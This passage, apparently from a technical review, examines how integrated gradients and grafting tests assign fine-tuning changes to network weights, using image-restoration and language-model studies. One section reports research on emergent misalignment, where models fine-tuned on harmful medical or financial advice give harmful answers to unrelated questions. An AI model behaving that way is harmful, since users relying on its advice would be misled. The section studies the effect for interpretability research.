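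*Not How Many, But Which* (2026) reports similar evidence from three Qwen2.5 language models, in which only selected subsets of the parameters were trained on mathematics problems. Randomly selected parameters changed about as much as carefully selected ones, but training them left the models' predictions almost the same as those of the base models.

However, selecting by size of change is not always worse than selecting at random. In *All-in-one Image Restoration for Unknown Degradations Using Adaptive Discriminative Filters*, Park, Lee and Chun (2023) started from a network that removed rain, noise and blur. They fine-tuned a copy for each task and scored its filters with the shared network as the baseline. Then they froze the shared network, added new filters at the selected positions and trained only those. The table gives the average PSNR over the three tasks. With no added filters,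 the average was 29.90.

| Filters added per task | Random | Size of change | Integrated gradients over weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29.93 | 30.12 | 30.38 |
| 3% | 29.98 | 30.28 | 30.58 |
| 5% | 30.03 | 30.38 | 30.65 |

Selecting the filters that changed most beats random selection in every row, but it needs 5 per cent of the filters to match what integrated gradients achieves with 1 per cent. It may do better here than in Xie and colleagues' experiment because each copy learned only one task. In their experiment, a single round of fine-tuning taught the network to remove both blur and noise, so a large change could have come from learning either task.

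This study also tests the rule that the baseline should lack the ability in question. The shared network could already do all three tasks, so the scores measured only what specialization added, but they were still useful for choosing where to train further.

Park, Kim and Chun (2024), in *Contribution-based Low-Rank Adaptation with Pre-training Model for Real Image Restoration*, applied the scores to whole regions of a network. They pretrained the network on artificial damage and fine-tuned it for six kinds of real damage. The early and late layers scored far higher than the middle ones, which hold most of the parameters. In the blur-removal test, training only the early and late layers (7.0 million parameters) gave 32.41 decibels, training only the middle layers (22.1 million) gave 31.64, and training the whole network gave 32.84.

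That agrees with the scores, but the test is coarse. The early and late layers also process the image at a higher resolution, which could make them better layers to train regardless of their scores. Biases and normalization parameters scored higher than the ordinary weights, which is a more practical finding. Xie and colleagues' published code blends the biases along the path but scores only the filters, so even if it kept the signs, its scores would omit part of the change in f.

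### A baseline that copies its input

Feng and colleagues wanted one network to learn to correct images for rain, haze, snow and low light, in that order, without forgetting the earlier tasks. For each new task, their method finds a small set of filters and trains only those.

The baseline is a network that returns its input unchanged. According to the published pseudocode, it is made by fine-tuning the rain-removal network on rainy pictures, with the same pictures as the correct answers. The target is the current network after all of it has been trained on the new task for 1,000 steps. Integrating between the two networks is used to select between 2.05 and 2.89 per cent of the filters. All other weights then return to their previous values, and a further 150,000 steps of training change only the selected filters.

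To check the selection, Feng and colleagues reset filters in the finished networks to the copying baseline. The table gives PSNR in decibels.

| Filters reset | Haze | Snow | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.52 | 27.85 | 20.23 |
| 0.1%, selected by score | 23.15 | 26.34 | 19.29 |
| 0.1%, random | 26.95 | 27.75 | 20.76 |
| 1%, selected by score | 16.10 | 20.19 | 13.16 |
| 1%, random | 18.79 | 23.73 | 18.01 |
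| Damaged picture, no repair | 15.55 | 18.94 | 9.72 |

At 0.1 per cent, the selected filters clearly matter more. Resetting them lowers the result on haze by 4.4 decibels, compared with 0.6 for random filters. At 1 per cent the contrast is much weaker, because resetting random filters also loses 8.7 decibels on haze, about three quarters of the 11.4 lost with the selected filters. On snow, the two are almost level at 1.5 per cent, with 20.42 decibels after resetting selected filters and 20.67 after resetting random ones.

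On low-light images, resetting a random 0.1 per cent of filters raised PSNR by 0.5 decibels and resetting 0.5 per cent raised it by 1.6, but resetting 1 per cent lowered it by 2.2. PSNR is sensitive to overall brightness, so a small accidental brightening could explain the gains. Whatever the cause, resetting filters evidently does more than remove an ability.

Resetting all the selected filters reduced the output to roughly the quality of the damaged picture on every task. For haze, the output was nearly identical to the hazy input, so the network had stopped repairing the picture rather than started producing rubbish. This result doesn't show that the scores found where the ability is, because the long training run had changed only the selected filters. Training would have had to put the new ability in whichever filters the method selected, and resetting them would have removed it.

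The experiment shows that training about 2 to 3 per cent of the filters is enough to learn a task. Park, Lee and Chun also trained an equal number of randomly placed filters and compared the quality of the repairs, but Feng and colleagues report no such comparison. Without one, their experiment can't show whether the scores choose better places than chance.

The random resets are also hard to interpret. Most of the randomly chosen filters had learned nothing about haze, so resetting them replaced values from the rain-removing network with values from the copying network. The loss of 8.7 decibels probably comes mostly from mixing two incompatible networks, or from damage to filters that every task uses.

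### A side branch instead of an ancestor

The copying network has some advantages as a baseline: it cannot repair anything, its output has the same content as its input, and it can be reused for every later task. But the target was not trained from it. Both were trained from the rain-removing network, so the path between them includes the difference between removing rain and copying the input, as well as the changes from training on the new task.

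The two-weight network f = θ₁θ₂ illustrates the consequence. Suppose the rain-removing network has weights (θ₁, θ₂) = (2, 1). Training it to copy its input lowers θ₁ to 1, which gives the baseline (1, 1). Training it on haze instead raises θ₂ to 3, which gives the target (2, 3). With the copying baseline, θ₁ scores 2 and θ₂ scores 3. With the rain-removing network, the target's true ancestor, as the baseline, they score 0 and 4. The copying baseline therefore gives θ₁ two fifths of the total, although training on haze never changed it.

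The measured quantity removes some of this, since a weight that matters only for rain has little effect on the loss for hazy pictures. But a weight that matters for several tasks still gets credit for the earlier task. For snow and low light, the difference also includes the filters trained on the tasks in between.

This may help explain why the selected filters overlap so much. Of those chosen for low light, 54.1 per cent had already been chosen for haze or snow, although the earlier selections covered only about 4 per cent of the network. Some filters may be useful for every repair, but the difference between the copying and rain-removing networks is also part of every path, and it could be a large part after only 1,000 steps on a new task. Feng and colleagues caution that different tasks may rely on the same filters. They also leave out the subtraction that Xie and colleagues used to separate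 blur from noise.

The obvious alternative baseline is the network just before it starts training on the new task. It needs no extra training, and the path from it to the trained network covers only the changes made by training on that task. It may be a poor baseline if it alters hazy pictures in odd ways, but that is easy to check. A purpose-built baseline is easier to defend when the researchers train it first and then train the target network starting from it, as Xie and colleagues did.

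### Testing with the baseline that produced the scores

Both groups reset filters to the baseline θ′ they had used to compute the scores. The scores divide up f(θ) − f(θ′), and resetting a filter undoes its part of the change from θ′ to θ. Such a test therefore favours scores computed with θ′ as the baseline.

If f is linear, the scores from a baseline exactly match how much f drops when each weight is reset to that baseline, so the test favors whichever baseline it resets to. Suppose f = θ₁ + θ₂, with a pretrained model at (4, 0) and a fine-tuned model at (5, 2). Resetting θ₁ and θ₂ separately to their pretrained values lowers f by 1 and 2, which are also their scores from the pretrained baseline. Setting each to zero lowers f by 5 and 2, which are their scores from the zero baseline. The pretrained baseline therefore ranks θ₂ higher and the zero baseline ranks θ₁ higher, and each ranking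 is wrong on the other baseline's test.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove a similar result for inputs. A common test replaces the pixels that a method ranks highest and measures how fast the prediction falls. For a linear model, integrated gradients is among the best methods when the test replaces pixels with zero, but plain gradients do best when it adds random noise to them instead. On a ResNet-50 image classifier, the ranking of more than 15 methods also depended heavily on the replacement. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) argues more generally that a test that changes features and measures the effect is itself an attribution method, so agreement with it shows that two methods are similar, not that either is faithful.

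The problem is most serious where Xie and colleagues compare baselines. In the nine-layer network, they also computed scores from random initialization and from zero weights, then reset the top 1 per cent of filters from each ranking to the super-resolution baseline. Going by the values printed with their example pictures, resetting the filters found with the super-resolution baseline produced 94 per cent of the change that replacing the whole network would cause on a blurry picture, compared with 22 per cent for zero weights and 6 per cent for random initialization. On a noisy picture, the figures were 37, 17 and 14 per cent.

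This result fits the argument for the pretrained super-resolution baseline. Scores computed from a baseline of zero or random weights also include what the network learned about enlarging pictures, so they should be worse at finding what the later training added. But the test covers only the later training, so it can't show that the pretrained baseline is better for other purposes. The reverse test, in which Xie and colleagues reset filters to zero or to random values, was uninformative because the pictures came out with severe brightness problems.

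Some of the results are informative despite the circularity. Size of change uses the same baseline as integrated gradients but still did badly, so the slopes must add information. The retraining experiments are also less affected by the circularity, because training finds new values for the filters and success is measured against the clean original.

### What an independent test would need

The best check is a case where the right answer is known in advance. *AttributionLab* (2023) provides one for attribution over inputs, using artificial pictures whose background is a known, nearly black colour. Integrated gradients passed the test when the baseline was that colour but failed when it was pure black, so a small error in the baseline was enough to spoil the scores.

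Researchers can control which weights learn a particular task. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) does this with language models. It trains the whole model on one task, but only two chosen layers on a second task, which includes wrong labels that the model has to memorize. It then tests whether each method for locating memorization identifies those two layers.

The design needs the first task because, if the other layers were simply frozen, their weights would not change, and any method that compares the model before and after training would find the right layers automatically. A version for image restoration could train every filter to remove noise but let only a chosen 1 per cent learn from blurry pictures. One could then check whether the filters that score highest for blur are the chosen ones, and whether they still are when the path starts from zero or from random weights.

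When the answer is not known, it helps to combine resetting with grafting, as *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention* (Liao, Bao and Cao, 2026) does with fine-tuned versions of CLIP. Together, the tests can show that other changes support the same predictions, but both use the pretrained model as the reference point, so they cannot determine which baseline is best.

The random controls could also be stronger. Randomly chosen filters may have barely changed during fine-tuning, in which case resetting them does almost nothing. A fairer control would use filters from the same layers as the selected ones that changed by about the same amount. The tests should measure error against clean originals, on images not used in the scoring, and should include other kinds of damage as well as the one under study.

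## Tests on language models

If weights score highly against the pretrained baseline, grafting their fine-tuned values into the pretrained model should bring over much of the new behaviour, and resetting them to their pretrained values in the fine-tuned model should remove much of it. On language models, researchers have mostly tested grafting, and they have ranked the weights by single gradients or learned scores more often than by full integrated gradients.

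### Grafting a few thousand parameters

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, used grafting to locate the skills that fine-tuning adds. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a very small model by current standards, on 13 classification tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is positive or whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they looked for a small set of parameters whose fine-tuned values would give the pretrained model the skill.

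The grafted model has weights θ′ᵢ + γᵢΔᵢ, where γᵢ is 1 for a grafted weight and 0 for any other. To find a good set, Panigrahi and colleagues let each γᵢ take values between 0 and 1 and adjust them all by gradient descent on the task loss L. By the chain rule,

∂L/∂γᵢ = Δᵢ · ∂L/∂θᵢ

which is a first-order score, computed at the current grafted model. The search starts with only the 0.001 per cent of parameters that moved furthest, so its first step uses scores from very near the pretrained model. It then recomputes them over 100 steps as the graft changes.

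The final grafts contain at most 0.01 per cent of the parameters, or fewer than 8,500. With the larger training sets, grafted models averaged 91.3 per cent on single-sentence tasks and 80.9 per cent on two-sentence tasks, compared with about 92 and 84.3 per cent for full fine-tuning. Choosing the same number of parameters by how much they had changed worked much worse, as it did with image filters.

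One of their experiments comes close to comparing the zero and pretrained baselines. When they zeroed the parameters outside the chosen set instead of giving them their pretrained values, the model lost the skill completely, even when the set contained 90 per cent of the parameters. This would be expected if the skill relies on the pretrained model's general knowledge of language. But the experiment compares two ways of filling in the remaining parameters, rather than two rankings computed from different baselines.

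How well small grafts perform also depends on how the model was trained. The main experiments used plain stochastic gradient descent. With the AdamW optimizer, no small graft performed well until the researchers added a penalty on the total size of the weight changes. Integrated gradients would still divide the whole effect among the weights of an AdamW-trained model, but there may be no small group of weights that accounts for most of it.

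### Grafting at one position in the text

A transformer normally uses the same weights at every position in a text. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) switch between pretrained and fine-tuned weights from one position to the next to find out when the model uses what it learned in fine-tuning.

The models tested were GPT2-XL, Pythia-2.8B and versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 1.1, all fine-tuned on invented facts about which actors appeared together in films. Each dataset had 1,000 sets of facts, written as about 10,000 short texts. A test sentence named one actor and stopped just before the co-star's name. An answer counted as correct if the right name was among the model's five most likely next tokens.

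Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and at the last token before the answer almost matched the full fine-tuned model. Using them everywhere except those two places gave accuracy near zero. In some cases, one of the two places was enough. Nief and colleagues conclude that a model can add the new fact to its representation of the actor as it processes the name, or retrieve the fact just before answering. Retrieval just before answering was much stronger in Gemma and Llama than in GPT2-XL and Pythia. The overall pattern also appeared when they trained Gemma on 20 Wikipedia articles about films released after the model, though the effect of each place alone was weaker.

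Nief and colleagues then separated the facts from the format. Models that learn "A starred with B" generally fail to learn "B starred with A", so a model trained on only one direction can serve as a control that has learned the format but not the fact in the tested direction. They grafted parts of a model trained on both directions into this control at the last token. In Gemma and Llama, grafting the attention output matrices and the feedforward blocks (the parts of each layer that process each position separately) from the last quarter of the model recovered most of the performance. This amounts to using a control as the baseline, so that little of the credit goes to general practice with the format.

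An ordinary weight score adds up the weight's effects at all positions, but integrated gradients can separate them. Suppose a weight matrix W turns the activation xₜ at position t into Wxₜ, and let δₜ be the gradient of f with respect to that output. The total score of the matrix is

Σₜ ∫₀¹ δₜ · (ΔW xₜ) dα

where ΔW is the fine-tuning change to W, and both δₜ and xₜ come from the blended model at α. Each term of the sum is the matrix's score at one position. The terms require little extra computation and still add up to the matrix's full score, so they could show whether a change matters when the model reads the name or when it is about to answer.

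### How well one gradient predicts a graft

Sun and colleagues provide the most direct check of first-order scores. They graft one component at a time into the base model, where a component is an attention head or a single neuron in a feedforward block. The exact effect of component c is

E(c) = average over prompts of [f(θ′ with c from θ) − f(θ′)] / [f(θ) − f(θ′)]

or the share of the gap between the two models that c closes by itself. The first-order version replaces the numerator with a prediction from the gradient at the base model:

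A(c) = average over prompts of [Σ Δᵢ · ∂f(θ′)/∂θᵢ] / [f(θ) − f(θ′)], summed over the weights i in c

As before, f measures how closely an internal activation aligns with the direction that represents an instruction. The researchers used six kinds of instruction from IFEval, a test whose requirements a program can check, such as writing in capitals or avoiding commas. They ranked the components of three Llama models by both scores. The table gives the time three graphics processors needed to score every neuron, and the average overlap between the tops of the two rankings.

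| Model | Overlap of top 20 heads | Overlap of top 1,000 neurons | Exact grafting, all neurons | First-order, all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66% | 80% | 25 hours | 6 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% | 53% | 5.6 days | 5 seconds |
| Llama-2-13B | 66% | 49% | 20 days | 28 seconds |

These models have hundreds of thousands of neurons, so two random lists of 1,000 would overlap by less than 1 per cent. The gradient therefore predicts the effects of grafting well, especially given how much time it saves. But it misses about a third of the most important heads and, in the larger models, about half of the most important neurons.

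The decline with model size may be partly due to the test. A list of 1,000 neurons is a smaller share of a larger model, which makes a high overlap harder to achieve. The overlap also doesn't show whether the missed neurons were near the cut-off or near the top.

Sun and colleagues use exact grafting to check the components that the gradient ranks highest. This catches components whose effects the gradient overestimates, but it can't recover those it underestimates, because they are left out of the check.

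### What a full path would add

A gradient at the base model can mispredict the effect of a graft because the weights inside a component interact. Each neuron in these Llama models has three sets of weights. The neuron multiplies the values produced by two of them, and the third scales the result. The earlier example, a product of three weights that each go from 1 to 2, is a simple version of such a neuron. Grafting all three weights raises f by 7, but the gradient at the start predicts a rise of 3.

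Integrating along a path that changes only this neuron would give exactly 7, by completeness. But every neuron would need its own path, which would take longer than grafting each one. The practical alternative is a single path that changes all the weights together, whose scores also include interactions between components.

Those interactions seem to matter, since Sun and colleagues found that removing a fairly small set of early neurons could make performance collapse abruptly, although no single neuron accounted for the behaviour. Suppose a signal s starts at 0, ten neurons each add 1 to it, and f = ReLU(s − 4). Grafting one neuron leaves f at 0, and the gradient at the base model is also zero. Grafting all ten raises f to 6. Along the full path, f starts to rise when α reaches 0.4, so integrated gradients gives each neuron a score of 0.6, and the scores sum to 6, the total change in f.

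The gradient at the base model can also overstate a weight's contribution. In the earlier example where either of two changes is enough, it scores each weight 1, whereas the full path scores each ½ and the gradient at the fine-tuned model scores each 0. Nief and colleagues could restore some facts at either of two positions, and those cases may be of this kind.

The full path divides up the effect of changing everything together, so we should not expect it to reproduce the effects of single grafts more accurately than the gradient does. A better test would graft whole sets, such as the top 1,000 neurons from each ranking, and compare how much of the gap they close. Sun and colleagues do not include integrated gradients over weights in their comparison. Going by their timings, a 50-point path would take about 5 minutes for the smallest model and 23 minutes for the largest.

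The full path would also measure the contribution of weights outside the grafted components. The scores of all weights, divided by the gap, must sum to 1. Sun and colleagues graft only the query and output matrices of each head, because heads can share key and value matrices. If the heads and neurons together scored 0.7, the remaining 0.3 would come from the weights they don't graft.

### Merging with the scores

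The same scores can guide model merging. Sun and colleagues replace negative scores with zero, then weight each fine-tuned model in proportion to its score for each component. They tested this on three descendants of Llama-2-13B, specialized in code, instructions and mathematics. The table gives average results on six benchmarks, then the averages without IFEval.

| Models merged | Best other method, all six | Sun and colleagues, all six | Best other method, without IFEval | Sun and colleagues, without IFEval |
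|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code + instructions | 34.53 | 37.75 | 34.78 | 34.51 |
| Code + mathematics | 33.74 | 33.16 | 35.74 | 34.92 |
| Instructions + mathematics | 36.74 | 37.65 | 37.92 | 37.61 |
| All three | 36.99 | 37.79 | 38.10 | 36.91 |

The score-based method has the best overall average for three of the four combinations. But its whole advantage comes from IFEval, and another method always does better on each of the other five benchmarks. When the score-based method merges the code and instruction models, the result scores 53.97 on IFEval, compared with 40.30 for a plain average and 35.51 for the instruction model alone.

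This result is consistent with the scores identifying weights that matter for following instructions, though the localization experiments were also based on IFEval. A control that randomly shuffled the scores among the components would show how much the result depends on which component gets which score.

### Learning an order of weights

Arora and colleagues learn a ranking instead of computing it from a formula. For weights, their groups are mostly single rows of the weight matrices. Each group H has a score s_H, which starts at zero. At every step, the method picks a random number k and sets the group's blending fraction to

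α_H = σ(s_H + c)

where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and c is chosen to make the fractions add up to k. The weights in group H then sit at fraction α_H of the way from one model to the other. The method measures a loss ℓ on the blended model and changes the scores to reduce it.

Because all the scores start at zero, every group begins with the same fraction, t = k/N, where N is the number of groups. The first blended model is therefore θ′ + tΔ, a point on the straight line that integrated gradients uses. The slope of the loss with respect to the fraction of group H is

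D_H(t) = Σ Δᵢ · ∂ℓ(θ′ + tΔ)/∂θᵢ, summed over the weights i in H

Averaging D_H(t) evenly over t would give the group's total integrated-gradients score. The sigmoid multiplies the slope by t(1 − t), and the rule that the fractions must sum to k subtracts the average slope over all groups. With k drawn uniformly and plain stochastic gradient descent, the expected change in s_H at the first step is

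−(η/6) · (IG*_H − average of IG* over all groups)

apart from an error that shrinks as N grows. Here η is the learning rate and IG*_H is the integral of 6t(1 − t) · D_H(t) from 0 to 1. The minus sign gives higher scores to groups that lower the loss.

The factor 6t(1 − t) is 1.5 at the middle of the path and 0 at both ends. If a behaviour appears only at t = 0.95, the gradients there get a weight of 0.285, so the first step largely misses it. Arora and colleagues show that drawing k from a distribution that favours very small and very large values makes the path weights equal and gives ordinary integrated gradients, minus the average.

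The theorem does not describe all their experiments, because they trained the weight scores with Adam. Adam divides the gradient by its size plus a small constant, and the result depends on that constant. If the constant is large compared with the gradients, the result resembles the theorem's. If it is tiny, the first step depends only on the fraction of the path over which a group does better than average. A group that is 10 units better than average over 30 per cent of the path and 1 unit worse over the rest has an average advantage of 2.3, but with a tiny constant the first step would lower its score.

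In later steps, the blended model leaves the straight line because the groups no longer share the same fraction. Leaving the line can help when groups duplicate each other. If either of two groups is enough, integrated gradients may give them equal scores, while a learned ranking can place one near the top and the other much lower. A small set taken from the top of the list then leaves out the duplicate, but a low rank no longer means the group has little effect on its own.

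### Comparisons with gradient scores

In an experiment on refusal in two Llama chat models, the learned ranking separated the behaviour from general abilities better than Expected Gradients did.

Arora and colleagues tested ways of ranking connections on a toy network where the real connections were known. They trained the network to reproduce a fixed set of connections between 128 inputs and 128 outputs, but forced the signal through only 16 units, which created unwanted connections alongside the real ones. They then ranked all the connections and set the low-ranked ones to zero, so the baseline was zero. Gradient-based and learned rankings both did far better than ranking connections by size. A version of integrated gradients was best at identifying the real connections, while the learned ranking was best at keeping the loss low as more connections were removed.

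The difference is understandable because the learned ranking directly minimizes the loss, so it can keep an unwanted connection that happens to compensate for another. The ranking that produces the best small network may therefore not be the best guide to which connections perform the intended computation.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when narrow training makes a model misbehave more widely. For example, a chat model trained to give harmful medical advice may also give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Arora and colleagues used emergent misalignment to test whether the trained behaviour and its wider effects come from the same weight changes.

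The tests used chat models fine-tuned on harmful medical or financial advice, and on several harmless habits that also spread beyond the training examples. One dataset paired French questions with German answers, to test whether the model would then answer English questions in German. Other datasets taught the model to write like a pirate or use British spelling. Each run used 7,200 training examples and LoRA updates to the attention and feedforward matrices.

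The researchers computed the scores with the chat model just before this fine-tuning as the baseline and the fine-tuning loss as the loss. They then used grafting, which keeps the changes to the highest-ranked rows and leaves all other rows at their earlier values. Keeping 0.1 per cent of the changes recovered almost all of the improvement in loss on held-out examples, but less of the improvement on the training examples. The remaining changes evidently included a good deal of memorization.

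Less than 1 per cent of the changes was enough to restore the trained behaviour, while the wider effects usually needed more. In some datasets, a very small graft preserved the trained behaviour and removed nearly all of the wider effect. In others, such as medical advice in Qwen2.5-14B, grafts that restored the trained behaviour also restored the wider effect.

The same weights could still drive both the medical answers and the wider effects. Suppose every row adds to one shared signal, and questions about medicine need a weaker signal to produce harmful answers than other questions do. A small graft would then affect only the medical answers. The ranking also used the loss on the training task, so it wasn't designed to find the weights behind the wider effects. A ranking with f set to the rate of harmful answers on unrelated questions would target those effects directly.

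The comparison included a random ranking, Expected Gradients, and first-order scores using gradients taken at either end of the path. All the gradient methods used the same starting model, so the experiment compares ways of using gradients from one baseline rather than different baselines. Arora and colleagues' written conclusions cover only the learned ranking.

### Effects that components share

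In *Specialist Mediators*, Asiaee (2026) measured how widely the effects of fine-tuning spread when every weight is trained. He fine-tuned Pythia-410M on mathematics problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions (MMLU) or biomedical questions (PubMedQA). He then ran the base model and replaced the activations of chosen components with those of the fine-tuned model on the same text, without changing the base model's weights.

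The tests measured the log-probability of the correct answer, including the special token that marks its end. The table gives the share of the improvement recovered using the five highest-ranked of the 408 components, all the attention heads, all the feedforward blocks, or both heads and blocks.

| Task | Top five components | All heads | All feedforward blocks | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 34% | 74% | −161% | 100% |
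| MMLU | 93% | 94% | 75% | 100% |
| PubMedQA | 103% | 103% | 104% | 101% |

The mathematics improvement is spread across many components, and even 16 of them recover only 69 per cent of it. It also depends on how components combine, because the feedforward blocks alone make the model worse than the base, but adding the attention heads recovers the full improvement. On PubMedQA, either the feedforward blocks or the heads alone are enough to recover the improvement. Adding the separately measured effects of the blocks and the heads would give −87 per cent of the improvement on GSM8K and 207 per cent on PubMedQA.

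Some of this sharing is specific to swapping activations. If component u feeds component v, which feeds the output, then v's activation includes the effect of u. Swapping either one can recover the full improvement, so Asiaee warns that single-component scores can count an effect twice. If fine-tuning changed only u's weights, then with the pretrained baseline u would get the whole score and v would get none, even though v's activation also changed. The activation results are therefore only indirect evidence about how spread out the important weight changes are.

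The concentrated results on MMLU and PubMedQA also have a simpler explanation than localized knowledge. The token that marks the end of the answer accounts for 89 per cent of the improvement on MMLU and about 60 per cent on PubMedQA, but only 6 per cent on GSM8K. The MMLU and PubMedQA models therefore learned in large part to stop after answering. The MMLU model stayed near chance at choosing the right option, and the PubMedQA model answered "yes" to 99.7 per cent of the questions.

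Asiaee tested a gradient score only on a small artificial transformer in which he had fine-tuned three known heads. In the hardest version, he added three decoy heads whose activations changed a lot but barely affected the output. The table gives the average overlap between the selected and true heads, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. An overlap of 1 is a perfect match.

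| Ranking | No added changes | Noise in other heads | Decoy heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order score | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| One swap at a time | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Adding the best head at each step | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Size of activation change | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.48 |

The gradient did about as well as testing each head alone, given the large variation between runs. Size of change was a perfect guide until the decoys appeared. This again favours methods that account for how a change affects the output, but it also shows that size can look like an ideal guide when the test is easy.

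Knowing which components were important to an effect did not help much in choosing which layers to train. Asiaee trained LoRA updates in selected layers, keeping the number of trainable parameters equal across comparisons. On GSM8K, layers chosen from the ranking gave an average loss of 1.310, compared with 1.278 for random layers and 1.227 for small updates in every layer. On the other tasks, the ranking's advantage was smaller than the variation between runs. The selection used only the attention heads' scores, although feedforward blocks were among the most important components, so a selection that included them might have done better.

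Asiaee also proves a result that applies to weights directly. Suppose we keep the fine-tuned values in one region and reset all the other weights. If Δ_out is the part of the delta that we discard, the increase in loss is at most

−∇L(θ) · Δ_out + (β/2) · ‖Δ_out‖²

where β limits how sharply the loss can curve. The first term is the first-order prediction from the gradient at the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning tends to make that gradient small, which leaves a limit based mostly on the size of the discarded changes. This is useful for resetting weights that barely moved. For grafts like those of Panigrahi and colleagues, which discard almost the entire delta, the limit is likely to be far too loose to explain why they work.

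### The missing head-to-head comparison

A search of papers published since June 2025 found no study that computes integrated gradients from several of the four baselines on the same language model. The closest comparison is on image networks. Its test resets filters to one of the baselines, which favours the scores computed from that baseline.

Pythia-410M would suit such an experiment because its starting weights are public. This allows a comparison of scores from four baselines: zero weights, the original random weights, an average over fresh random draws, and the pretrained model. The task-vector origin doesn't need a separate run for scores of single weights.

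The invented film facts used by Nief and colleagues would be good to teach the model, because it can't have learned them in pretraining. Researchers could train all the weights on ordinary question answering but let the film facts change only a randomly chosen 1 per cent of the feedforward neurons, so they would know which neurons should hold the facts. The question answering would still change the other neurons, so the pretrained baseline wouldn't succeed merely because those neurons scored zero. Resetting the chosen neurons should remove the facts. If it didn't, the facts would be stored elsewhere and the test would be invalid.

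The test could measure the log-probability of the correct actor minus that of a wrong actor who appears equally often in the training texts. The main result would be the share of the chosen neurons that appear in the top 1 per cent of each ranking, which would be 1 per cent by chance. Because the chosen neurons learn two tasks, their parameters may also change more than those of other neurons. A ranking by size of change is therefore an essential control, as are the first-order scores from both ends of the path.

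The experiment should then test each ranking with the same four swaps. One grafts the ranking's top neurons from the fine-tuned model into the pretrained model. The other three reset those neurons in the fine-tuned model to their pretrained values, to zero, or to their original random values. Reporting the results for every ranking on every swap would show how much each ranking benefits from being tested against its own baseline. Every path also needs enough points to pass the completeness check.

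If the argument for the pretrained baseline is right, its scores should identify the chosen neurons most reliably. A baseline of zero weights should better predict which neurons the finished model depends on, including those formed during pretraining. If zero weights identified the chosen neurons equally well, the choice of baseline would matter less in practice than the two-weight examples suggest. If the size of the weight change also identified them equally well, the gradients would add little.

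A second version could test the earlier example of an ability and the gate that controls it. Researchers would first train one set of neurons on the facts, using prompts that contain a code word. They would then train only a second set, so that the model answers without the code word. Scores that use the checkpoint between the two stages as the baseline should pick out the second set, while scores that use the original pretrained model should include both. Deleting the first set should still remove the answers.

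The experiment should use several random seeds, because Asiaee found that rankings from different training runs had an average correlation of 0.96 on GSM8K but only 0.44 on MMLU. It should also compare stochastic gradient descent with AdamW, because the choice of optimizer strongly affected the grafts of Panigrahi and colleagues.
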